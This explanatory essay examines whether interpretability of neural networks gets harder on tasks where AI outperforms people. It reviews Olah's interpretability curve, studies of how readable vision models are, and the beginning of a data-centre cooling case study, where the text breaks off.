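# Does interpretability get harder on tasks where AI outperforms people?

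## What it means to understand a system that is better than you

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how that computation produces its outputs. Most of its successes have been on tasks that people also do well, such as recognising objects in photographs. If a researcher claims that part of an image recogniser responds to wheels, anyone can check whether the photographs it responds to contain wheels.

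Other networks perform superhuman tasks, meaning tasks at which a system reliably does better than the best people, whatever the reason. A controller for a data centre's cooling plant sets pumps and fans from many sensor readings at once, and can use less energy than experienced operators do. A program that plays Go, the board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, wins with moves that strong players would have rejected. Someone examining such a system may not know that the patterns it uses exist, and so has nothing to check a claim about them against. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) records a conjecture by Olah, who then led interpretability research at OpenAI, that networks become easier to interpret up to about human skill and harder beyond it. Whether this is true matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that outperform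 their supervisors.

### Networks, features and the tools for finding them

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and produces a score for "dog". Engineers supply examples rather than choosing the weights themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. Olah told the podcast 80,000 Hours that networks now do many things that no person knows how to program directly, such as classifying images.

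A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. If raising or lowering that activation also moves the network's output towards or away from blue things, the neuron stands for blue. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions in activation space instead. Suppose a layer has just two neurons and "blue" lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for blue, and an input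 with activations (4, −3) scores 0. The first neuron is more active on the second input, where blue is absent, so its activation alone would be misleading.

None of this requires a feature to have a name. Human concepts are ones people already have and can name, while machine concepts are ones a network uses but people lack. Barez and colleagues define concepts to include both, but note that most research has dealt with concepts people readily understand and that the rest remain underexplored.

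A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether they carry a chosen concept. To look for wheels, the researcher labels a thousand photographs by whether they contain a wheel, records the network's activations for each, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score. For superhuman tasks, the main problem is the labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that probing finds only concepts the researcher was already looking for.

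Sparse autoencoders avoid that restriction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations using a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If h is the list of activations, z the list of features and ĥ the copy, a standard version of training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in the feature list. A layer of 1,000 neurons might yield 8,000 features, of which 40 are active for a given sentence. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should be. But each feature is only a number, so a person or language model has to look at the inputs on which it is most active and guess what they have in common, using concepts the guesser already has.

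An attribution map shows which parts of an input most affected the output. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it, and a good attribution map of such a photograph would highlight the fingers. But on a Go board, a map might mark six stones without showing what about them mattered. Tests in 2018 also found that some attribution methods produced maps that did not depend on the model at all.

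### How game programs choose a move

Describing Go and chess programs requires four more terms. A policy network suggests moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. A value network estimates who will win from a position, for instance a 70% chance for Black. In tree search, the program looks ahead by trying a promising move, then the likely replies, then the answers to those. It uses the value network to evaluate the positions where it stops, and plays the move that did best in the search. In self-play, the program generates training games by playing against itself. Training adjusts the value network to better predict the results of those games, and the policy network to better predict the moves the search selected. Nothing in this process pushes the program towards the concepts human players use, though it may learn some of them anyway.

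Search can also work without any learned parts. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), quoting an article by the journalist Oliver Whang, describes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It scored billions of positions, up to 12 moves ahead, using rules its designers had written. The designers could read every line of the code, but no person could follow the billions of positions. Current engines combine search with a learned network, so explaining the network explains only part of why an engine chose a move.

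### Three things "understanding" can mean

Someone who claims to understand why a program made a move may mean that they know what its internal features stand for. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish this knowledge from the ability to locate a feature. A researcher might reliably find a feature, switch it on and off and measure what changes, yet be unable to state what distinction it draws. People usually mean this failure when they call a network's concepts alien, but the feature may stand for a familiar concept that nobody has managed to read. Daniel Filan, in a comment on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, observed that neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering ordinary human concepts from the wiring of brains.

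A person can also know how features combine into an output. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021) gives small examples from an image classifier. A wheel neuron and a window neuron both raise the activation of a car neuron. Neurons for bright colours suppress another neuron, which therefore responds to black-and-white pictures. Each step is easy to understand, but there may be very many of them. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks a complete read-out of a network could be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, and people could still understand it.

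A further kind of understanding is knowing why the pattern holds in the world. If engineers found that their cooling controller slowed one pump whenever two temperatures drifted apart, and traced exactly how the weights produced this, they would still want to know why it saves power, which depends on the plumbing. Olah once wrote, in a passage Hubinger quotes, that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. That seems right for wheels and cars, where the reader already knows about cars, but too strong where nobody had the relevant knowledge. A researcher could establish that a network relies on some texture in a tissue sample without knowing why that texture is associated with the disease.

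By Sharkey and colleagues' definition, a person understands a network's decisions if knowledge of the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals. Someone could meet that definition without knowing why the patterns the network relies on hold. That may be enough for a supervisor, but it will not be enough for a Go player or a biologist who hopes to learn something from the machine.

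### Three tests of an explanation

Explanations of networks are often plausible but wrong. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people looked at the text that most strongly activated a direction in a language model and wrote down what they thought the direction meant. Their answers were very different depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Researchers want a faithful explanation, one that matches what the network does, and they have three main ways of checking for it.

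The simplest test of understanding is prediction. Barez and colleagues measure the usefulness of an explanation as the rate at which people correctly predict the network's behaviour with it, minus the rate without it. A prediction is correct if it matches what the network does, even if the network gets the task wrong, so a weak chess player can, at least in principle, test an explanation of a strong program. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test of this kind that involves teaching a person a hypothetical "superhuman chess concept", showing them new positions, and comparing their judgements with the machine's. The test's weakness is that rough correlations can be enough for a decent score.

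Intervention, which is more demanding, involves changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, a researcher can take activations from a language model as it processes "the capital of Italy is", insert them while it processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer becomes Rome. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that disabling the component removes the behaviour, that leaving only that component working preserves it, and that random components of the same size do not have the same effect. Interventions also work on features that nobody can name, but then they establish only what a feature does inside the network, not what it means.

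In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) argued for the stricter standard of understanding a component well enough to replace it with something written by hand without losing performance. His example was a group of neurons in an image classifier that appear to detect curves. Setting their activations to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and a hand-written curve detector recovered half of that loss. Christiano liked the experiment but did not think it settled much, because the sample was small, zeroing neurons may do so much damage that even a crude replacement recovers half of it, and curves may be among the easiest things in the network to understand. A replacement at least as good as the original would be far more informative. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, had described a similar standard in the comments on Hubinger's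 post, where the goal is a readable network that can replace the original without affecting final accuracy.

Few explanations come close to this. Sparse autoencoders allow a weaker version of the test, in which researchers replace a model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. When this was done to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, using 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the features, whether or not anyone had named them, missed a good deal of what the model was doing.

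The replacement standard is attractive for superhuman tasks because it doesn't require individual neurons to make sense. Christiano expected many of them to be messes of unfamiliar concepts, and thought people might still write an algorithm they fully understood that performed as well as the network. But a system can meet this standard without giving people much insight into its choices. Deep Blue meets it trivially because it was written entirely by hand, yet its designers could not have said why a particular move was good except by pointing to the search.

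### Four reasons people do worse than a machine

AI outperforms people for at least four reasons, and there is no obvious basis for expecting all four to make interpretability equally hard.

One reason a machine may outperform people is that the task involves too many variables or allows too little time. Any engineer might recognise each relation between the variables, but the machine can handle hundreds of them together every few minutes. In that case, people would probably already have names for what the model's features represent, and the difficulty would be in understanding how the features combine.

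Sometimes the signal a model uses is too faint for people to perceive. A reader's comment under Christiano's post describes a network that identifies which chemical messenger a neuron uses from electron microscope images of neural tissue, which people did not know how to do. The researchers suspected that the network was using slight differences in the size and shape of tiny sacs in the cell. A cue like that is an ordinary concept once it is magnified. A probe is little help in finding it, because nobody knows what to label, but comparing images might help.

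A task may also depend on concepts nobody has formed, which is the case Olah's conjecture is about. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can grasp once they hear them from distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. They argue that the second kind is possible because a network's internal states could in theory have more properties than there are finite descriptions, but they grant that whether trained networks use any such property is an empirical question. This counting argument applies equally to a network that recognises cats, so it gives no reason to expect interpretability to be harder above human skill than below it.

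Finally, the search may be too deep for people to follow, as with Deep Blue. The reason for a move then lies in the vast number of positions the program examined and discarded, so even a good understanding of the network's features will not reveal it.

Each case below fits at least one item on this list, and several fit more than one. A Go move can look strange because it relies on a pattern that no player had named, or because it wins a fight forty moves later. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the machine's concepts have become alien.

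## Image classifiers before and after they matched human accuracy

Olah drew his conjecture as a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. As Hubinger describes it, the curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression that predicts house prices, for example, is a short list of coefficients, one of which might be the value of an extra bedroom. Somewhat larger models are much harder to read. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that are only rough approximations. A small network might have no feature for "dog" and rely instead on some mixture of fur, brown patches and grass. With more capacity, networks form crisper concepts, and the curve rises until models reach about human performance. Past that point, Olah expects the curve to fall as the concepts stay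 crisp but become increasingly alien.

Hubinger's one comparison in support of the climb is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. Both are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. AlexNet dates from 2012 and InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, from 2014. Olah added more observations in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post named after the dip in the curve. He wrote that a network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no layer between input and output, and very hard with one. Larger networks for digits and tiny pictures are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. He had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and he asked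 people not to take it too seriously.

The list ends with InceptionV1, which later networks have far surpassed, so it contains no evidence about the fall. The dip comes from models having too little capacity, which gives no reason to expect a fall. The prediction of a fall depends on a separate idea, that people may lack the best concepts for a task.

Olah also offered rival explanations for the climb. One is overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training images instead of learning general patterns. ImageNet is harder than a set of handwritten digits, so networks trained on it may overfit less and have cleaner features as a result. Another is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them across overlapping sets of neurons. Later vision models may do less of this, for unknown reasons. The pattern may also be a quirk of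 vision models, perhaps only of the ones Olah studied. He suspected a mixture of these explanations. If superposition is the main cause, the dip comes partly from examining neurons one at a time, and a sparse autoencoder could shrink it without any change in the network's concepts. Neither overfitting nor superposition gives a reason to expect a change at human-level accuracy.

"Alien" here means hard to learn, but not necessarily incomprehensible. When a commenter asked Olah about a Go program, he said he hoped people could still understand its abstractions with effort. He said the curve slopes downward because the abstractions, though very useful to anyone who internalised them, would take more and more work to internalise. He had seen a little of this in image classifiers, which had taught him more than he needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. A dog breeder would presumably have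 found those features less surprising, so on this account, how alien a concept is depends on who is trying to learn it. Hubinger suggested that the curve might not fall at all for a human overseer with AI assistance.

### Objections to the shape of the curve

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip exists in language models. In an exchange reproduced in the post on the valley, he points out that one-layer transformers (the standard design for language models is the transformer) are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models had turned out to be very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that this might still fit the curve, because one-layer transformers could belong at the far left with linear regression, and today's large models might not have crossed the valley yet.

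That reply keeps the curve consistent with the evidence but makes it hard to test. Without an independent way to locate the valley, one can place any model that is easy to interpret to the left of it and any model that is hard to interpret inside it. Another commenter guessed that the difference lies in the input. Text comes in discrete units, which may suit clean, logical algorithms, while an image network has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Olah himself thought that superposition was the main difficulty in language models and that vision was quite different. It is therefore doubtful that one curve describes both language and vision models.

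Another suggestion in the same discussion was to change what the vertical axis measures. One-layer transformers are easy to understand partly because they do so little. Suppose a researcher can explain all 10 features of a tiny model and 1,000 of the 100,000 features of a large one. The amount of capability people understand has grown a hundredfold, while the share has dropped from 100% to 1%. Someone who wants to learn from the model should care about the amount, but a supervisor should care more about the share, since whatever might go wrong could be in the 99,000 unexplained features.

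Christiano's objection is also that an average can hide differences between parts of a network. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he worried that researchers would move to larger models too early, because as models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder. He thought the least interpretable parts were in some sense the ones to aim for. If he is right, cleaner wheel and curve detectors in InceptionV1 are weak evidence about how the rest of the network compares with AlexNet. Christiano offered this tentatively, noting that he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability research and that Olah had a great deal, including with tiny models. He was less worried about the size of networks. He expected that if people learned to understand small pieces well, they could automate the steps involved efficiently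 enough to cover even the largest models.

Filan's comparison with neuroscience is a reason not to take every unreadable neuron for an alien concept. But in his review of Hubinger's post, he also questions the apparent successes. He wrote that image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they get bizarre pictures that look like nothing in particular. A neuron that responds to photographs of wheels, but more strongly to a swirl of coloured noise, is not simply a wheel detector. Olah's general answer to pessimists was that in 2013 many people thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and that critics tend to change their criteria once there is progress. This is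 a fair reason to keep trying, but it doesn't address whether interpretability gets harder once models surpass human skill.

Researchers might also find exactly the right concept and still be unable to grasp it. Most people could describe a leading string theorist's concepts only as vaguely related to other concepts they don't understand, and better brain scans would not help them. People might develop intuitions for a machine's concept, as they would for a new sense, if its activations were fed to them through the nerves of the skin or a brain implant, but this is speculative and nobody has shown that it would work. More ordinarily, some string theorists' students learn the concepts after years of study. This fits Olah's picture of understanding that takes increasing effort rather than hitting a barrier, but years of study are little help to a supervisor who must approve or reject a decision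 today.

### Whether the world settles which concepts a network learns

The curve falls only if the concepts that work best on a task can differ from human ones. One reason to doubt this is that some concepts seem to fit the world better than others. Trunks, branches and leaves occur together, so recognising a tree lets anyone predict a lot about it, and aliens would probably form the same category. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a general version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes it as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost any kind of mind to the same concepts.

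Critics answer that "tree" is an easy case. A concept such as betrayal depends on how human minds work, though learning it would still help a system that has to deal with people. The more serious problem is that concepts don't fall on a single scale from worse to better. Two systems could predict equally well with different category boundaries, so a network could reach and surpass human skill without ever using human concepts. Some of the mistakes image classifiers make suggest this, such as labelling a dark, shiny stone a sea lion. Defenders of convergence reply that ImageNet is a narrow test on which a classifier can score well with bad concepts, and that classifiers' low-level features, such as edge, curve and colour detectors, do look familiar.

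A more recent version of the idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, concerns only networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, despite differences in design and training data, and even when one network handles images and another text. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists several challenges to this hypothesis. Large networks can look more similar than they are because common similarity measures rise with a network's width and depth. Once researchers correct for this, the remaining similarity is mainly agreement about which items are close neighbours. Networks can also behave alike while representing things very differently.

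If the hypothesis is broadly right, strong networks should arrive at the same concepts as people wherever people already have good ones, and the curve should not fall there. The networks should still agree with one another where people have no good concepts, so an alien concept would be a feature that many independently trained networks share and no person can name. Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that people can understand a feature, but it would make unreadable features easier to take seriously, since a feature that recurs across networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

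*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers alien concepts unlikely for ordinary perceptible objects, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people use. But in physics and mathematics, people have repeatedly replaced their concepts with better ones, and a more capable system would probably continue to do so. The same might happen with concepts that exist only for a particular activity, such as the pieces in chess. If this is right, photographs of everyday objects are a poor place to look for a fall in interpretability.

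Mahner and colleagues looked for features shared by 162 vision models. They calculated how similarly each model represented every pair of 22,248 photographs, which covered 1,854 kinds of object. They then summarised each model's similarities as 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals, for example, and another to red things. To measure how widely a dimension was shared, they paired it with a counterpart in each of the other 161 models and averaged the agreement, where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for separate runs on the same model, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

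The team then showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what they had in common. People could find nothing in common for 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. For 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, they saw a common object or idea, sometimes together with a common appearance. These models therefore had very few dimensions that were both widely shared and unreadable, which would suggest a convergent alien concept. Most of the unreadable dimensions were specific to particular models, but these contributed about as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities as the shared ones did.

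A model's average score for sharing was unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04 across 101 models) or its size, so networks showed no sign of moving away from common, readable concepts as they improved. But the test favoured human concepts, because the photographs came from a collection designed to span the objects people have words for, and most of the models were built for tasks people find useful. Mahner and colleagues describe testing visual content with little human relevance as an important next step. They also found that the training task mattered. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images, the one trained to classify objects had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least widely shared. Networks may therefore agree on readable concepts largely because people chose training tasks that call for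 them.

### Whether people find newer classifiers harder to read

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of image classifiers with five people who had labelled most of an ImageNet test set in a year-long experiment. The test accepted several correct labels for photographs of several objects. On this measure, 111 classifiers (30%) performed at human level and only four, all from the EVA family, did better.

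Even those four may not be superhuman in a meaningful sense. People supplied the labels, and some are wrong, so a network that has learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, can outscore a careful person without detecting anything the person missed. ImageNet can therefore help test whether interpretability rises as models approach human accuracy and peaks near it, but it offers little evidence on whether interpretability falls once models surpass people.

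In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured readability directly in nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included pairs in which one network had trained on about a million images and the other on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network. A unit was either a neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. The researchers recorded more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks, and 30 people were tested on each unit.

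For all nine networks, people were right about 80% of the time. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (an image network based on the design used for language) were slightly harder. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to readability. When the experimenters replaced the photographs in the explanation with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, people did worse overall, and worse still on more accurate networks.

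GoogLeNet is the same network as InceptionV1, Olah's example of a network with crisp concepts, so these results start roughly where his observations end. According to the curve, readability should have kept rising from GoogLeNet until networks reached human accuracy, but it did not. The results don't contradict Olah's comparison with AlexNet, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not include AlexNet or anything simpler.

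The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units in all of the networks. In the standard test, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the team repeated the test with less extreme images, starting with ones at about the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the explanations were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not much about how it responds to other images.

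Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another problem with this test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated it for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network, a ResNet-50, and 53.6% for the other, a vision transformer. They could still rule out the wrong answer by looking at the weakly activating examples. If those were all pictures of corn, for instance, the unit was clearly not a corn detector. After Colin and colleagues corrected for this advantage, the transformer ranked as more readable than the ResNet-50, reversing their original order. So the small differences in the 2023 ranking are not reliable, although the absence of any large improvement probably is.

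Their own experiment used sparse autoencoders, which should reduce the effect of superposition, and gave participants harder tasks. After seeing examples of a feature, they either clicked where they thought it would be active in a new image or described what it represented. The team tested six vision transformers. Two were trained in the traditional way, on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on large collections of images, in some cases with captions. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

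| Model | Learned from | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
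| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were less readable than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled photographs. As one possible explanation, Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may match or exceed people on many benchmarks partly by developing "superhuman" features, which are effective but make little sense to people. This explanation would fit Olah's view.

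The other results suggest a more mundane explanation. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP, yet people scored roughly eight points lower on them. Readability was associated with how concentrated a feature's activity was. Features that respond to a small part of an image, such as a wheel, were easier to understand than features spread across the whole scene. A diffuse feature can represent something ordinary, such as "indoor scene", and still be hard to guess from a heatmap. The correlation between a model's average concentration and its pointing score was 0.91. The correlation also held for the written descriptions, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because a pointing test favours features with a definite location. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was much more readable than its predecessor and is one of the most capable of the six models.

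The paper concludes that readability is unrelated to capability, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between pointing score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, and the correlation between the plausibility of descriptions and accuracy at outlining objects was −0.77. Neither was statistically significant, but with so few models a moderate decline could easily go undetected. The results rule out a strong, general improvement in readability as accuracy rises. They also show a gap between two styles of training, which may or may not be related to skill.

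Participants' confidence may also be an unreliable measure of interpretability. In the table, they were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently.

Both experiments report averages, so neither answers Christiano's objection. Colin and colleagues mention a 2024 follow-up in which Zimmermann and two co-authors replaced the human judges with an automated measure. They found that the differences between models came mainly from a minority of very unreadable units, which they linked to superposition. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that the worst parts of a network deserve separate attention.

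### Whether more accurate classifiers see less like people

A larger group of studies compares networks with human or monkey vision. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used an online game to collect importance maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs. Players revealed the parts of a photograph they thought most useful for recognising the object. The team compared these maps with attribution maps from 84 networks, on a scale where 100% means that a network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other.

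Of the 84 networks, DenseNet121 agreed with people most, at 38%. Agreement declined among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly, but its agreement with people was only 22%, the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. People tended to pick out animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a spade, while networks relied more on the surroundings. In a second experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph contained an animal. The more accurate networks were again less like people in how they used the visible parts to decide.

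In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), the same research group then tested how well the activations of 135 networks predicted the firing of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. For years, better classifiers had been better predictors, but across this set prediction worsened as accuracy rose. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the firing as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. The accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the monkeys' neurons responded to faces, objects and things that go with faces. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, though the team saw the same trend in three larger public datasets.

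By 2025, Linsley, Feng and Serre had evidence of a turning point on three benchmarks, two based on monkey neurons and one on the human importance maps. In the best-known set of neural recordings, networks became better models of the brain as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, when they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that accuracy, they became worse models. An EVA network from 2023 that outperformed people was no closer to the monkey data than a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped predict similarity to the brain among the less accurate networks, but nothing about design or training predicted it among the more accurate ones.

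The turn comes too early to fit Olah's curve, although the rise and fall looks much like it. It comes at 70% accuracy, well below the level of the four networks that beat people. People were still better at the task than the next networks, so those networks cannot have started to diverge because they had exhausted human concepts. Shortcuts, such as recognising a fish by the angler's fingers, are a more likely reason, since many may be left to exploit once a network has learned the fish's obvious features. Fel and colleagues consider shortcuts as likely an explanation of their findings as superhuman skill.

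The fall may also be partly due to comparing networks that differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying design, size and amount of data. Similarity to neural recordings levelled off but did not decline. If C is the computing power used in training, in rescaled units, their fitted curve for neural similarity is 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16, which approaches 0.48. The networks' patterns of confusions kept growing more similar to those of primates, along the curve 1 − 1.4C^−0.06. That curve approaches a perfect score of 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing power. Most of the networks trained on one to two million images at most, so the study does not cover the web-scale models at the top of Linsley's charts.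 It does show that networks can become larger and more accurate without becoming less similar to neural recordings.

Two studies suggest that a network's similarity to people depends more on what it learns to distinguish than on how capable it is. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks that learned only a few very broad categories matched people's judgements of which objects are alike better than any of the pretrained models in the comparison, many of which had trained on far more data. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. On 1,008 test images, none agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The more robust networks were no closer to people than the rest, although one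 might expect such training to push networks towards the features people use.

The human maps and monkey recordings test whether networks solve the task as primates do, not whether people can interpret the networks. A network that relies on the angler's fingers is unlike a person, but anyone can understand what it is doing. Another network could use exactly the parts of an image that people use, yet encode them in a way nobody can follow. A fall in similarity is therefore at most indirect evidence that networks have become harder to interpret.

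Experiments that measured both how closely networks agree with people and how easy the networks are to read found little connection between the two. In Zimmermann and colleagues' data, networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to read. Colin and colleagues compared readability with the overlap between the image regions that networks and people rely on, and the correlation with the pointing score was only 0.14. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, was not linked to readability either. Only agreement on broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass, went with readability, with a correlation of 0.84 on one of their two datasets and a statistically insignificant 0.71 on the other.

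Fel and colleagues tried to repair the mismatch by adding a term to the training objective that penalises a network for relying on different parts of an image from those people use. With this "neural harmonizer", a vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by four points. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that harmonised networks also predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any other networks they tested. So accuracy on photographs does not require a network to depart from human vision. But a harmonised network's features may be no easier for people to read, because relying on the same image regions as people is only weakly linked to readability.

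## Data-centre cooling: energy patterns operators had missed

Few image classifiers clearly outperform people, but cooling plants run by learned controllers use less electricity than those run by rules that experienced engineers write.

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a typical large data centre, fans blow the hot air across pipes of cold water, and the warmed water flows to a cooling plant. A chiller cools the water by refrigeration, with a compressor that uses a lot of power. A cooling tower uses less power. Its fans move outside air through the water, and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. The tower cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach in that day's air. The towers may be enough in cold weather, but in warm weather the chillers run too and pass their heat to a separate loop of condenser water,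 which the towers cool. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that cooling accounts for 7–30% of a data centre's energy demand.

The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that draws 11 megawatts, 10 of them for computers, has a PUE of 1.1, and a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. An industry group introduced the measure in 2007. According to Uptime Institute's *Mixed resiliency at the edge*, people have long used it for more than its original purpose, for instance to rank data centres against each other.

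### Why people run a plant below its best

Engineers write rules, based on experience and basic physics, that control a cooling plant's equipment automatically. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists 12 settings for one building, including the temperature of each chiller, the number of towers running and the flow of condenser water. Even if each continuous setting could take only four values, there would be about 10 million combinations. The best combination depends on the weather and the amount of heat to remove, and it shifts as equipment ages. For example, mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months, until cleaning immediately restores its efficiency.

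Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, add that every data centre has its own design and surroundings, so a model tuned for one may not suit another. Joe Kava, Google's vice-president for data centres, said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* that the company had already adopted all the obvious best practices, and that people found it hard to see how all the variables interacted.

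An invented example shows how a sensible rule can waste energy. Suppose an operator can choose the condenser water temperature. The compressor uses 100 kW when the water is at 14 °C and 5 kW more for each degree above that. The fans use 80 kW divided by the number of degrees between the water temperature and the wet-bulb temperature, because the water gets harder to cool as it nears the wet-bulb temperature.

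| Weather | Water temperature | Compressor | Fans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool day (wet-bulb 10 °C) | 12 °C | 90 kW | 40 kW | 130 kW |
| Cool day | 14 °C | 100 kW | 20 kW | 120 kW |
| Cool day | 22 °C | 140 kW | 7 kW | 147 kW |
| Warm day (wet-bulb 18 °C) | 20 °C | 130 kW | 40 kW | 170 kW |
| Warm day | 22 °C | 140 kW | 20 kW | 160 kW |
| Warm day | 26 °C | 160 kW | 10 kW | 170 kW |

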